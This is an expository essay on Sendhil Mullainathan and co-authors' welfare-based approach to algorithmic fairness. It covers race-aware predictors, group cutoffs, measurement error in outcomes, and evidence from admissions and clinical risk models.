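# Sendhil Mullainathan on algorithmic fairness as a welfare and design problem

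## Stating the goal: fairness as a constraint or as a preference about outcomes

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how statistical predictions affect different social groups, and how to design the predictions and the decisions that use them so that the results are just. Courts, banks, employers and colleges use such predictions to decide whom to release before trial, lend to, hire and admit. Most of the early research came from computer scientists, who looked for ways to make the prediction algorithm fair. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and his co-authors start instead with the results of the decisions and the value society puts on them.

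Mullainathan is the Peter de Florez Professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with appointments in economics and in electrical engineering and computer science, according to MIT's profile *Sendhil Mullainathan*. In *Sendhil Mullainathan*, a portrait for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Simison (2025) reports his view that AI is "too important to leave to computer scientists". Two joint papers contain most of his argument about fairness. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), he, the Cornell computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economists Jens Ludwig and Ashesh Rambachan argue that a preference for fairness should change how a decision-maker uses a prediction but not how the prediction is estimated. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018, revised 2019), Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under stated conditions, for any simplified model there is a more complex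 one that is both more accurate and more equitable.

### The screening decision

Both papers deal with screening decisions, in which someone uses predictions to choose people from a larger pool. For example, a college with 1,000 applicants for 100 places wants to admit those who will perform best. It uses past students' school grades, test scores and later performance to estimate a function, the predictor, that turns a new applicant's features into a predicted outcome. It then ranks the applicants by that prediction and admits from the top until the places run out. The lowest prediction among those admitted is the cutoff. Hiring, lending and bail decisions follow the same pattern, with predictions of productivity, repayment and appearance in court. In all these settings, the records may include protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race and sex whose use in decisions is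 restricted by law.

The college may care how much students learn but have records only of their grades. Economists call learning the outcome of interest, $Y^*$, and grades the measured outcome, $\tilde{Y}$, so that $\tilde{Y} = Y^* + \Delta Y$, where $\Delta Y$ is measurement error. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) use this equation to divide the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts. The first is a difference in base rates, which is a real average difference between the groups in the outcome of interest. The second is measurement error that differs between the groups, and the third is the algorithm's own estimation error. Better data and a better measure of the outcome can shrink the two errors, but the difference in base rates comes from the wider society, and no change to the algorithm removes it.

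Kleinberg and Mullainathan define efficiency as the average qualification of the people a college admits, and equity as the fraction of them who come from the disadvantaged group. A college could compute both without knowing how the predictor works, even for a class that a committee had picked by hand.

### Remedies inside the algorithm

By 2018 researchers had several sensible ways to make a predictor fairer. The simplest is blinding, or withholding race from the predictor. A predictor that never receives an applicant's race cannot treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because of it, and anyone can check that race was withheld. Orchestras use the same idea when they audition players behind a screen.

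Blinding can fail because other features can reveal race. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They argue that a company with months or years of someone's online activity can delete the field that records a protected attribute and still have that information spread across the rest of the data, perhaps without knowing it.

A California law makes it possible to measure how much information about race remains after explicit mentions are removed. Passed in 2022, it has required prosecutors since about the start of 2025 to make their initial charging decisions from police narratives without explicit mentions of race, names or skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) took 1,445 police reports from 36 states and had a language model score each one for clues to the arrested person's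 race, such as neighbourhood, clothing, dialect and alleged offence. They then used a regression to predict from the scores whether the person was White. They measured its performance as the chance that it ranks a non-White case above a White case from the same county, which is 0.5 for blind guessing. The result was 0.821 with every clue available, 0.702 without the clues that the law removes, and 0.627 when locations, hairstyles and eye colour were removed as well. A model with little more than county demographics and the alleged offence scored 0.529. Relative to that baseline, the law removes only about two fifths of the usable signal. An experienced prosecutor may do better or worse than the regression, but the finding is relevant to predictive algorithms with many inputs because they are statistical models too.

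If the remaining features still reveal race, a popular approach is to remove these proxies too, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) adjusts the other features so that they carry as little information about race as possible, and tests this procedure on predicting re-arrest. Before the adjustment, models without race as an input still produced drastically different risk distributions for different races. Afterward, the distributions were nearly identical, and accuracy fell only slightly.

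That is a favourable case. But a postcode may both correlate with race and help a bank predict repayment, and then the bank cannot discard the information about race without losing some of the information about repayment. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's warning that withholding such variables often removes criteria with a justified bearing on the decision.

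Other researchers left the inputs alone and changed the training. Ordinarily, training looks for the predictor with the smallest error on past data. The method in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (2017) adds a charge for unequal mistakes, so that the quantity to minimise is, schematically,

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda_1\,|\text{gap in false positive rates}| + \lambda_2\,|\text{gap in false negative rates}|,$$

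where the gaps are between groups and the $\lambda$s set how heavily they count. The appeal is easy to see in criminal justice, where a false positive is a person whom the court treats as dangerous and who would not have reoffended. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica had reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, made that mistake about Black defendants at nearly twice the rate for White ones.

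Dwork and colleagues had earlier turned fairness into a hard constraint. Their designer minimises expected loss subject to

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every pair of people } x \text{ and } y.$$

Here $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities that person $x$ receives each possible decision, $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are, and $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task. Applicants who are similar in the relevant respects must have nearly the same chance of admission. The difficulty is finding $d$, and Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

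### Starting from the results

The economists start with preferences about outcomes and derive the rule from them. They imagine a social planner, a real or fictitious decision-maker who represents society's preferences, and give her a social welfare function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the planner expresses her view of equity by choosing how much each person's outcome counts. Economists derive tax systems in this way. They begin with how much society values an extra dollar in a poor household compared with a rich one, and work out which tax rates best serve that preference, rather than beginning with a list of properties that a fair tax formula must have. Rambachan and colleagues treat regulating algorithms as the same kind of problem as designing taxes.

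For the college, the welfare function in the 2018 paper has two ingredients, the average outcome of the admitted students and the fraction of them who come from the disadvantaged group. An invented example shows how this differs from a constraint. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 applicants belong to the disadvantaged group and that the college can choose among three classes of 100:

| Class | Average later grade | Students from the disadvantaged group |
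|---|---|---|
| A | 3.50 | 10 |
| B | 3.46 | 20 |
| C | 3.30 | 25 |

Statistical parity, a common definition of fairness, requires the admitted class to have the same group proportions as the applicant pool. Under that constraint the college must pick C, however much the last five places lower the class's grades. A planner who cares about equity may well pick B, and one who cares about it more will pick C. Either way, she has to state how much she values admitting an additional student from the disadvantaged group. A penalty during training is more flexible than a constraint, but it trades accuracy against a gap in error rates, and she would still have to find out how that tradeoff affects the admitted class.

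The planner derives everything else from the welfare function, including whether the predictor should see race. The 2018 paper derives, rather than assumes, that her wish for equity affects the cutoffs but not the predictor.

Rambachan, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ludwig set out the contrast at greater length in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020). In the approach they oppose, a designer picks a definition of a fair predictor and searches for the most accurate predictor that satisfies it. They object that a predictor can meet its definition and still lead to unequal results later, and that the definitions conflict with one another.

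In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove that calibration and balance conflict when two groups have different base rates (shares of positive cases). Calibration means that among people with a score of 30%, for example, about 30% in each group turn out to be positive cases. Balance means that positive cases have the same average score $p$ in both groups, and negative cases have the same average score $n$. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $\mu$, so $\mu = \mu p + (1-\mu)n$. Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if $p=1$ and $n=0$, which is perfect prediction.

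A designer who works with constraints therefore has to choose among them, and Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, point out that constrained optimisation offers little guidance on the choice. They also reverse the economists' reasoning, starting from a classifier's decisions and asking how much weight society would have to put on each person for those decisions to be the best ones. Any constraint that changes the decisions also changes these implied weights, so a designer who adopts one takes an unstated position on whose welfare counts. This seems to me the best argument for the planner's order of work, and it holds whether or not one likes her particular welfare function.

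*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) keeps this idea, but its planner scores a policy by how the policy distributes benefit across groups of the people subject to it, rather than by how well the admitted students perform.

### Who chooses, and what the numbers leave out

That difference matters for the objection Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe raise in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). They share the economists' dissatisfaction with fairness definitions. Under many of these definitions, an algorithm is fair if it treats people of equal "merit" equally, where merit means whatever the decision-maker wants to maximise.

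To illustrate this, they used the COMPAS data to compare the actual scores with two imaginary alternatives, one that lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised White defendants' by a point, and one that predicted reoffending perfectly. They counted the scores as fairer the closer Black and White defendants flagged by the tool came to reoffending at the same rate. The rates were 67% and 55% with the adjusted scores, 64% and 60% with the actual scores, and equal with perfect prediction, so fairness by this test improved at each step. Yet the estimated racial gap in average jail time was about 12 days with the adjusted scores and about 23 in both other cases, and perfect prediction more than doubled the spread of jail time across all defendants. The jail figures rest on a strong assumption, that the scores were as good as random among defendants with the same recorded features. The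 logical point doesn't depend on those figures, because a measure that takes merit as given cannot detect inequality that results from differences in merit.

This supports the planner so far, but Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to pick the objective function, and answer that it depends on who owns and controls the data and the algorithms. They would read the weights implied by an existing system as a measure of the social power of the people it affects. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, makes the related point that an applicant's welfare is different from a decision-maker's profit. The planner in the two papers is open to this criticism, because she measures efficiency as an average of grades, productivity or repayment. The 2020 working paper sketches an interpretation in which the outcome of interest is the applicant's own gain from admission, though its running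 examples are a worker's output and a borrower's repayment.

The economists concede a good part of this. Rambachan and colleagues call it an "important assumption" of their whole analysis that society agrees on the outcome, and they doubt that it always does. They ask whether a bail decision should depend only on misconduct before trial, and whether employers share one idea of a good employee. Their most telling example is a health care algorithm that Mullainathan had studied with Ziad Obermeyer and others. It was meant to direct the sickest patients to extra care, but it predicted the cost of treating them, which led to large racial disparities. One explanation is that cost was a convenient but poor stand-in for health. Another is that hospitals and insurers cared about cost, in which case better measurement would not have helped. In the working paper, the economists also model private firms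 that do not share the planner's preferences, but they leave disagreement over the outcome to future research.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, doubts that one can evaluate an algorithm apart from the institution that uses it. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he now holds that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail practice more than judges in mixed urban counties. A planner who cares about results would want to know this, but the economists' basic model has her set the decision rule herself and doesn't include judges who decide how to use the score.

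Narayanan also questions the screening model's assumptions that capacity and the planner's welfare function are fixed. The college in the example has 100 places, but a public agency could spend money on serving more people instead of on a better predictor, and under some conditions that does more good. On the welfare function, Narayanan draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract and discover what they prefer only by choosing between concrete policies.

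The planner can partly answer this last point. If the predictor is the same for every strength of equity preference, as the 2018 paper concludes, nobody has to fix that strength before the model exists. The college can estimate the predictor, look at the admitted classes that different cutoffs would produce, and argue about those, which is close to the procedure Lindblom described. But somebody still has to decide before training starts whether to predict grades, graduation or later earnings, and that decision settles much of what will count as merit. Kasy and Abebe's question therefore stays open, but it is no reason to go back to fairness constraints, which also need an outcome to predict. Narayanan also opposes going back, because he regards fairness metrics as at best diagnostics that designers should never treat as constraints.

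## Building the predictor: whether to include race

Once the college has chosen to predict later grades, it has to decide which facts about applicants the predictor should use, and race is the contested one. In the 2018 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues use a short theorem to argue that the college should include race whether or not it cares about equity.

### The theorem

Let $X$ stand for an applicant's features other than race, and $R$ for race, with $R=1$ for minority applicants. The predictor is a function $f(X,R)$. Let $S$ be the set of applicants the college admits to its $K$ places.

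An efficient planner cares only about performance. She picks the class that maximises $\phi(S)$, a score that depends on the predicted performance of its members. An equitable planner maximises

$$\phi(S)+\gamma(S),$$

where $\gamma(S)$ rises with the number of minority students in the class.

The theorem needs one condition on $\phi$, called monotonicity. It concerns two classes of the same size, each ranked from the highest prediction to the lowest. If every student in the first class has a prediction at least as high as that of the student with the same rank in the second, $\phi$ must score the first class at least as high. The average predicted grade satisfies this condition. A planner who wanted students of similar ability, so that one syllabus would suit them all, would violate it, because replacing the best student with a stronger one could make the class worse by her criterion.

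The efficient planner ranks everyone by $f$ and admits the top $K$. The theorem is that the equitable planner can reach her best possible class by ranking each group by the same $f$ and admitting the top $K_0$ white and the top $K_1$ minority applicants, for some $K_0$ and $K_1$ that add up to $K$. Her taste for equity changes those two numbers, and therefore the cutoffs, but not the predictor.

To prove this, start with any class that is best for her, say one with 80 white and 20 minority students. Replace them with the 80 white and 20 minority applicants who have the highest predictions in their groups. The number of minority students is the same, so $\gamma$ is unchanged. Within each group, the student at every rank now has a prediction at least as high as before, and this remains true when the two groups are ranked together. By monotonicity, $\phi$ has not fallen. The new class is therefore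 at least as good as the old one, so it is also a best class for her. The same argument works for any other split.

The swap leaves $\gamma$ unchanged only because $\gamma$ depends only on how many minority students are admitted. A planner who also preferred minority applicants from poor families might be worse off after the swap. She would still want the same $f$, but could no longer pick her class with only two cutoffs. The theorem leaves open whether race improves the prediction, but shows that if it does, a wish for equity is no reason to leave it out.

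Rambachan and colleagues later proved a more general version, which they call equity irrelevance. Their planner trains the predictor on every characteristic, including group membership, and aims only for accuracy. The result holds even when the groups differ in base rates and in the distribution of characteristics, and even when the outcome measure is biased against one group. Because the planner controls how the predictions are used, she gains nothing by withholding information from the predictor.

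### Why separate cutoffs do not rescue a blind predictor

To avoid controversy, a college might leave race out of the predictor and instead lower the cutoff for black applicants until it admits as many as it wants. But the black applicants it admits this way may not be the ones most likely to do well in college.

Here is an invented example. Let $T$ be an applicant's test score and $H$ their school grades, both on a small scale. Suppose that later success is $0.8T+0.2H$ for white applicants and $0.2T+0.8H$ for black applicants, that 80% of applicants are white, and that scores and grades have the same distribution in both groups. A predictor without race can then only average the two formulas. Its weight on the test is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, which leaves 0.32 for grades. Now take two black applicants, P and Q:

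| Applicant | $T$ | $H$ | Race-aware prediction | Race-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 2.60 | 1.64 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 2.20 | 2.68 |

P will do better, but the blind predictor ranks Q well ahead. However far the college lowers its cutoff for black applicants, it cannot admit P without also admitting Q, because moving the cutoff doesn't change the ranking.

Leaving out race doesn't change the ranking within each group if the groups differ only by a constant and the features have the same distribution in both. Suppose success is $0.8T+0.2H$ for white applicants and half a point less for black applicants with the same record. The blind predictor becomes $0.8T+0.2H-0.1$, which is wrong for everyone but ranks the members of each group correctly. With a separate cutoff for each group, the college can admit the same class it would have chosen with a race-aware predictor. If the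 feature distributions differ, some features partly stand in for race. The blind predictor then adjusts their weights to account for some of the half-point difference, which can change the ranking within a group.

The case for including race is strongest when a feature predicts success differently in different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues give unequal test coaching as an example. If coaching added the same number of points to every white applicant's score, a separate cutoff for each group would correct most of the error. If only some white applicants had coaching, a high score would be weaker evidence of ability for white applicants than for black ones. The predictor should then give the test less weight for white applicants, which a separate cutoff cannot do.

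### Biased inputs

Coaching is a mild case of a wider problem, in which a feature is less accurate for one group than for another. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that keeping race and sex out of such data often makes matters worse, though it is the intuitive response.

They imagine a firm that predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but the managers give every woman the lowest mark. A predictor without sex as an input has to treat a low rating as a sign of lower sales for anyone, so it underestimates the women. With sex included and enough training data, the predictor would learn that ratings predict men's sales but not women's, and it would give ratings no weight for women.

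In another example, white and black residents of a city commit crimes at the same rate and the police catch every offender, but half of all arrests of black residents are false. Black residents are therefore arrested twice as often as white residents. A race-blind predictor of failure to appear in court treats all arrests alike and rates black defendants as riskier. A race-aware predictor gives less weight to each prior arrest of a black defendant, so the predicted risks are equal.

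In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) predicted colorectal cancer over ten years for 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, about 69% of them Black. Family history is a standard risk factor, but doctors record it less reliably for Black patients. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, against 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants were slightly more likely to develop the disease. In the race-aware model, a reported family history raised the predicted odds of cancer by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. In the race-blind model, it raised them by 26% for everyone. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 74.4% were Black under the race-aware model and 66.1% under the race-blind one.

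That is a large change in who would get screened, but most of it seems to be of the constant kind. Ordering within the group barely improved: the chance that a Black participant who developed cancer ranked above one who did not rose only from 0.608 to 0.611. Few people report a family history, so correcting its weight moves few of them in the ranking. The larger effect was among Black participants without a reported family history, whose odds of developing cancer were 1.38 times those of otherwise similar White participants. A lower cutoff could have allowed for that, but working out how much lower requires a model that includes race.

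### The college admissions exercise

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their argument on the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988 (NELS), in which the US Department of Education followed a nationally representative sample of eighth-graders into their twenties. They kept the 4,274 white and 469 black respondents who had attended a four-year college. The features were high school grades, courses taken, extracurricular activities and scores on the survey's tests in mathematics, reading, science and social studies. The predicted outcome was a college grade average below 2.75, which about 18% of the white students and 30% of the black students had.

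They compared three linear models. The first had no information about race. The second used race to adjust the features so that black and white students had the same averages, which is similar to, but milder than, the procedures that strip out information about race. The third included race as an input. They then simulated a college that admits half the pool, working down separate lists of white and black applicants to produce classes with different racial mixes.

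Their first figure plots the share of each class that ends up with low grades against the share that is black. The race-aware model outperforms the other two at every point. In the 2019 article, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a college that accepts a class in which 14% of students get low grades. The class can be 7% black with the blind model, 11% with the adjusted features and 19% with the race-aware model.

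The second figure shows the reason for the advantage. It sorts the black students into ten bands of predicted risk under the blind model and under the race-aware one. If the models ranked the students in the same order, everyone would lie on the diagonal, but many don't. Some black students whom the blind model places in the ninth risk decile, close to the riskiest, are placed in the lowest by the race-aware model. These students are real-life versions of P. High school records relate to college grades differently for black and white students, and the blind model applies what is mostly the white relationship to everyone.

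The jump from 7% to 19% probably overstates how much this misranking matters, though. Black students were about 10% of the sample. If the simulated pool had the same mix, a college that admitted half the pool and had a class that was 19% black would have taken about 96% of the black applicants. Two rankings could then disagree about only 20 or so black students in a class of nearly 2,400. A blind ranking with its own cutoffs could produce almost the same class, with a slightly higher share of low grades. So the wide gap must come largely from a tradeoff in which a small difference in grades corresponds to a large difference in diversity. Ranking order matters much more to a college that admits only a third of its black applicants.

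The data also cover only people who attended college, and the relationship between school records and grades may be different for applicants whom every college turned down. Kleinberg and colleagues also set aside estimators that accept some bias in return for less variance. This omission is substantial because the data include only 469 black students and many features. A model that learns separate weights for a small group can fit noise in that group's data, and a designer may predict better by borrowing some of the weights from the larger group. A designer should therefore check on new data whether race improves a given predictor.

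### Later comparisons

The closest later study is *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* by Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024). After the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, they used four years of applications to a selective American institution to test the effect of removing race from an algorithm that ranks applicants for human review. Removing race made the top-ranked pool less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit. It had a greater effect on diversity than removing applicants' intended majors.

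This fits the 2018 argument but is not a clean test of it. Ranking algorithms in admissions usually predict a college's past decisions rather than later performance. If those decisions favoured minority applicants, a predictor trained on them includes the college's equity preference, which under the theorem belongs in the cutoffs instead. Lee and colleagues also retrained their models on random resamples of the same data and found that at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20% under any given policy. An individual applicant's rank can therefore easily change with the training sample, whether or not the model uses race.

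Most of the other evidence is medical, because many clinical formulas have included race and there is now a strong movement to remove it. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) compares predictions of lung function made with and without race. In the UK Biobank, a large British health database, adding race to a model that included height cut the average error for Black people by 47.4%. The gain fell to 40.3% when the model also included sitting height and waist circumference, and to 24.8% when immigration status was added. In an American survey, it fell from 29.5% to 0.9% with the body measurements, then rose to 10.7% with immigration status. For White people, the gain never exceeded 3%. Race was evidently a proxy for things the simpler models didn't measure. A designer who dislikes using race can sometimes measure those things instead, though collecting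 the extra data has a cost.

*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* shows a similar pattern. The three-year cardiovascular event rate was 35.9% for Black patients and 20.7% for White patients, but taking race out of the model would lower the prediction for a typical Black patient by only about 3 percentage points, since other predictors account for most of the difference. The American Heart Association leaves race out of its risk equations for fear that people would think it meant that risk was genetically determined, and offers a postcode-based deprivation index as an optional substitute. However, the index gives everyone in a postcode the same value, and neighbours can differ a great deal.

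*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compared six algorithms with and without race and found that including it had little or no effect on accuracy or fairness. This is compatible with the theorem, under which race is worth including only for the information it adds. But average accuracy is a poor way to detect the problem with P and Q, because a predictor can misrank the members of a small minority group with little effect on its overall accuracy.

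Removing race doesn't always hurt minority groups either. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* cites a lung cancer model in which removing race and ethnicity made fewer Black people, but more Hispanic and Asian people, eligible for screening. Kleinberg and colleagues would presumably answer that a planner who wants to screen more Hispanic and Asian people should lower the cutoff for those groups and keep the accurate risk estimates.

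The most interesting challenge to including race is that a better prediction is only useful if it changes a decision. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found that race and ethnicity made risk estimates substantially more accurate but brought surprisingly little clinical benefit. The vast majority of patients got the same recommendation either way. The others were close to the point where the benefits of a test equal its costs, so a wrong recommendation did them little harm. A later study that included heart disease and breast cancer also found a smaller benefit than expected, according to HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024).

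This probably does little to undermine the case for a race-aware predictor in admissions. A doctor can test everyone who would benefit, but a college with 100 places turns away many people who would have done well, and a misranked applicant can lose a great deal. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) allow that race-aware models may bring a more substantial benefit when they inform rationing. They also assumed that their race-aware models were accurate, so their figures leave out the risk of overfitting.

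Some objections to using race have nothing to do with accuracy. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) discusses several from the medical debate, including that race is a social construct and that many people find its use in risk assessment offensive. It replies to the first that prediction needs only a statistical association, not an explanation of it, which seems right. The second is harder to dismiss. In the 2018 model, $\phi$ and $\gamma$ score only the class. A planner who also cared how people feel about the procedure would add a term for this to her welfare function, and if that term were large enough, she could rationally choose the blind predictor.

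### When equity means equal errors

The theorem also depends on how the planner defines equity. Kleinberg and colleagues measure it by the number of minority students admitted. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, instead consider designers who want a low error rate for each group and, to varying degrees, a small gap between the two rates. In part of their analysis, the designer controls only the inputs, and someone else, such as a bank, chooses the algorithm.

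Whether group identity helps every such designer depends on the other inputs. The inputs are strictly group-balanced if the algorithm that is most accurate for group $r$ has a lower error rate for $r$ than for $b$, and the algorithm that is most accurate for group $b$ has a lower error rate for $b$ than for $r$. They are skewed towards a group if that group has the lower error rate under both algorithms. Liang and colleagues prove that banning group identity makes every designer worse off exactly when the inputs are strictly group-balanced, provided that the bank would prefer either of those two algorithms to having no information. With skewed inputs, some designers may lose nothing from the ban.

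They illustrate the value of using group identity with a test that classifies everyone in group $r$ correctly but only 60% of group $b$. Without the test, both groups have an error rate of 50%. With it, the rates are 0% and 40%. A designer who cares only about the gap between the groups would ban the test. But if she can treat the groups differently, she can add noise to the results of group $r$ until both have an error rate of 40%, which is better for everyone than 50%. By the same logic, a college that isn't allowed to consider race could have a reason to drop test scores, if it cares enough about equal error rates.

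Neither of the 2018 planners would add that noise, because it worsens the ranking of group $r$ without admitting any more people from group $b$. But for a designer who cares about the gap in errors, making predictions worse can be right. The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), states that giving up accuracy for both groups to increase fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed.

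## Applying the equity preference: outcomes, cutoffs and regulation

Once the college has a predictor, it still has to decide whom to admit. In the 2018 paper, the planner chooses how many applicants to take from each group. The working paper by Rambachan and colleagues, revised in 2021, derives the cutoffs from explicit welfare weights instead. It also allows for records that measure the wrong outcome, and for private firms that make the decisions themselves.

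### From weights to cutoffs

The planner gives each group $g$ a weight $\psi_g$ and chooses the set $S$ of accepted people that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in S}\psi_{g(i)}\,\mathbb{E}[Y^*_i],$$

where $\mathbb{E}[Y^*_i]$ is person $i$'s predicted outcome of interest. A larger weight on the disadvantaged group means that she values a success there more highly. Her best policy is to multiply each prediction by the group's weight, rank everyone by the result and accept people from the top. If the last person accepted has a weighted prediction of $\tau$, the cutoff for group $g$ is $\tau/\psi_g$, which is lower for a group with a higher weight.

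Suppose a college has four places and eight applicants, with these invented chances of success:

| Group | Predictions | Predictions × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 0.90, 0.70, 0.62, 0.50 | not applied |
| Disadvantaged | 0.80, 0.55, 0.50, 0.40 | 1.00, 0.69, 0.63, 0.50 |

With equal weights, the college takes the applicants at 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.62. One of them is disadvantaged, and the class has 3.02 expected successes. With a weight of 1.25 on the disadvantaged group, the applicant at 0.55 counts as 0.69 and displaces the one at 0.62. The class now has two disadvantaged students and 2.95 expected successes. The weight doesn't change the order within each group. The planner doesn't need to know her weight exactly, because any value between about 1.13 and 1.40 produces this class.

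The welfare function in the 2018 paper counts the minority students in the class, while this one values their successes. A student who is certain to fail therefore adds nothing here, whatever the weight, and a planner who wants a mixed class for its own sake needs the earlier version. The later version is more flexible because its weights can also depend on features such as family income, so poor minority applicants can have their own cutoff.

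### Predicting the wrong outcome

The example assumes that the predictions are of $Y^*$, but the college records only the measured outcome $\tilde Y$. The planner therefore trains the predictor on $\tilde Y$, then uses her beliefs about how $\tilde Y$ and $Y^*$ are related to convert its output into a prediction of $Y^*$ before applying the cutoffs. Rambachan and colleagues prove that with enough training data this is as good as working out her beliefs about $Y^*$ directly from the data.

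The conversion can change the class even if she has no preference for equity. Suppose the eight predictions are for measured success, and she believes that the records miss one in eight successes of disadvantaged students. The applicant at 0.55 then has a true chance of $0.55/0.875$, or about 0.63, and ranks above the advantaged applicant at 0.62 on chance of success alone. A correction that depends on other features can also reorder people within a group, which the weights never do.

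Much depends on those beliefs, because the training data don't contain $Y^*$, and the planner couldn't learn how $\tilde Y$ relates to it from more of the same data. But she can still use a measure that is biased against one group if she knows how it is biased. She would discard the data only if she thought $\tilde Y$ contained no information about $Y^*$.

The health-care algorithm that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied, which predicted cost instead of illness, shows what can happen when nobody makes the correction. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at one hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for a programme of extra nursing and appointments, and doctors considered those above the 55th for it. The developers had left race out of the inputs.

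The researchers compared the scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score was roughly calibrated as a prediction of cost. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to care and worse treatment by the health system. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients therefore had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

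To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is often quoted, but no real predictor would reach it just by changing the outcome, because the swap relies on health that the hospital could observe only afterwards. A better guide is what happened when the researchers trained new models on three different outcomes, again without race, and looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile:

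| Outcome predicted | Black share of group | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Separate cutoffs would not have made this change unnecessary, because they leave the ranking by expected cost unchanged. A patient with severe diabetes who rarely saw a specialist could still have ranked below a healthier patient who saw specialists often.

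The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to replace cost as the prediction target with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

### When an extra feature does harm

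The choice of outcome also affects which features are worth including. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, study a court that wants to predict crime but has data only on arrests. Let $X$ be the features already in the model and $Z$ a candidate to add, such as how heavily the police patrol a defendant's neighbourhood. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the prediction is linear in $Z$ and

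$$\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y^*,Z\mid X)=-\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(\tilde Y,Z\mid X),$$

then leaving $Z$ out gives predictions of the true outcome that are at least as good, and usually better.

To see how the signs can differ, suppose two people have the same arrest record but only one lives in a heavily policed area, and the area itself has little effect on behaviour. Where there are more police, fewer offences lead to the same record, so the person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes and will probably commit fewer in future. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests gives them a higher risk score even though they probably pose less risk.

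They tested this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They used real rearrest data but simulated future offences, since no one can observe them all. The model without neighbourhood did better whenever they assumed that defendants from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. It did worse when they assumed those defendants were sufficiently more likely to offend. Which model is better therefore depends on which assumption is true, and the simulation doesn't establish that.

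Their health-care test uses data that include the true outcome, though the data are a synthetic copy of hospital records, released by Obermeyer and colleagues. Both models predicted costs. One used 150 features, including demographics and past spending, and the other used 128 measures of current health. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who turned out to have at least three chronic diseases.

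This is consistent with equity irrelevance, because Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use the prediction of arrests or costs directly, whereas the planner in the working paper first converts it. If she knows how many offences go with an arrest in each neighbourhood, she wants neighbourhood in the predictor because she needs it for the conversion. The advice to include every feature therefore depends on how good the conversion is. A court that buys a risk score and doesn't convert it may do better without the neighbourhood feature. To decide whether to leave the feature out, the court still needs a belief about $Y^*$, but only about the sign of one relationship, which is easier to judge than a full conversion.

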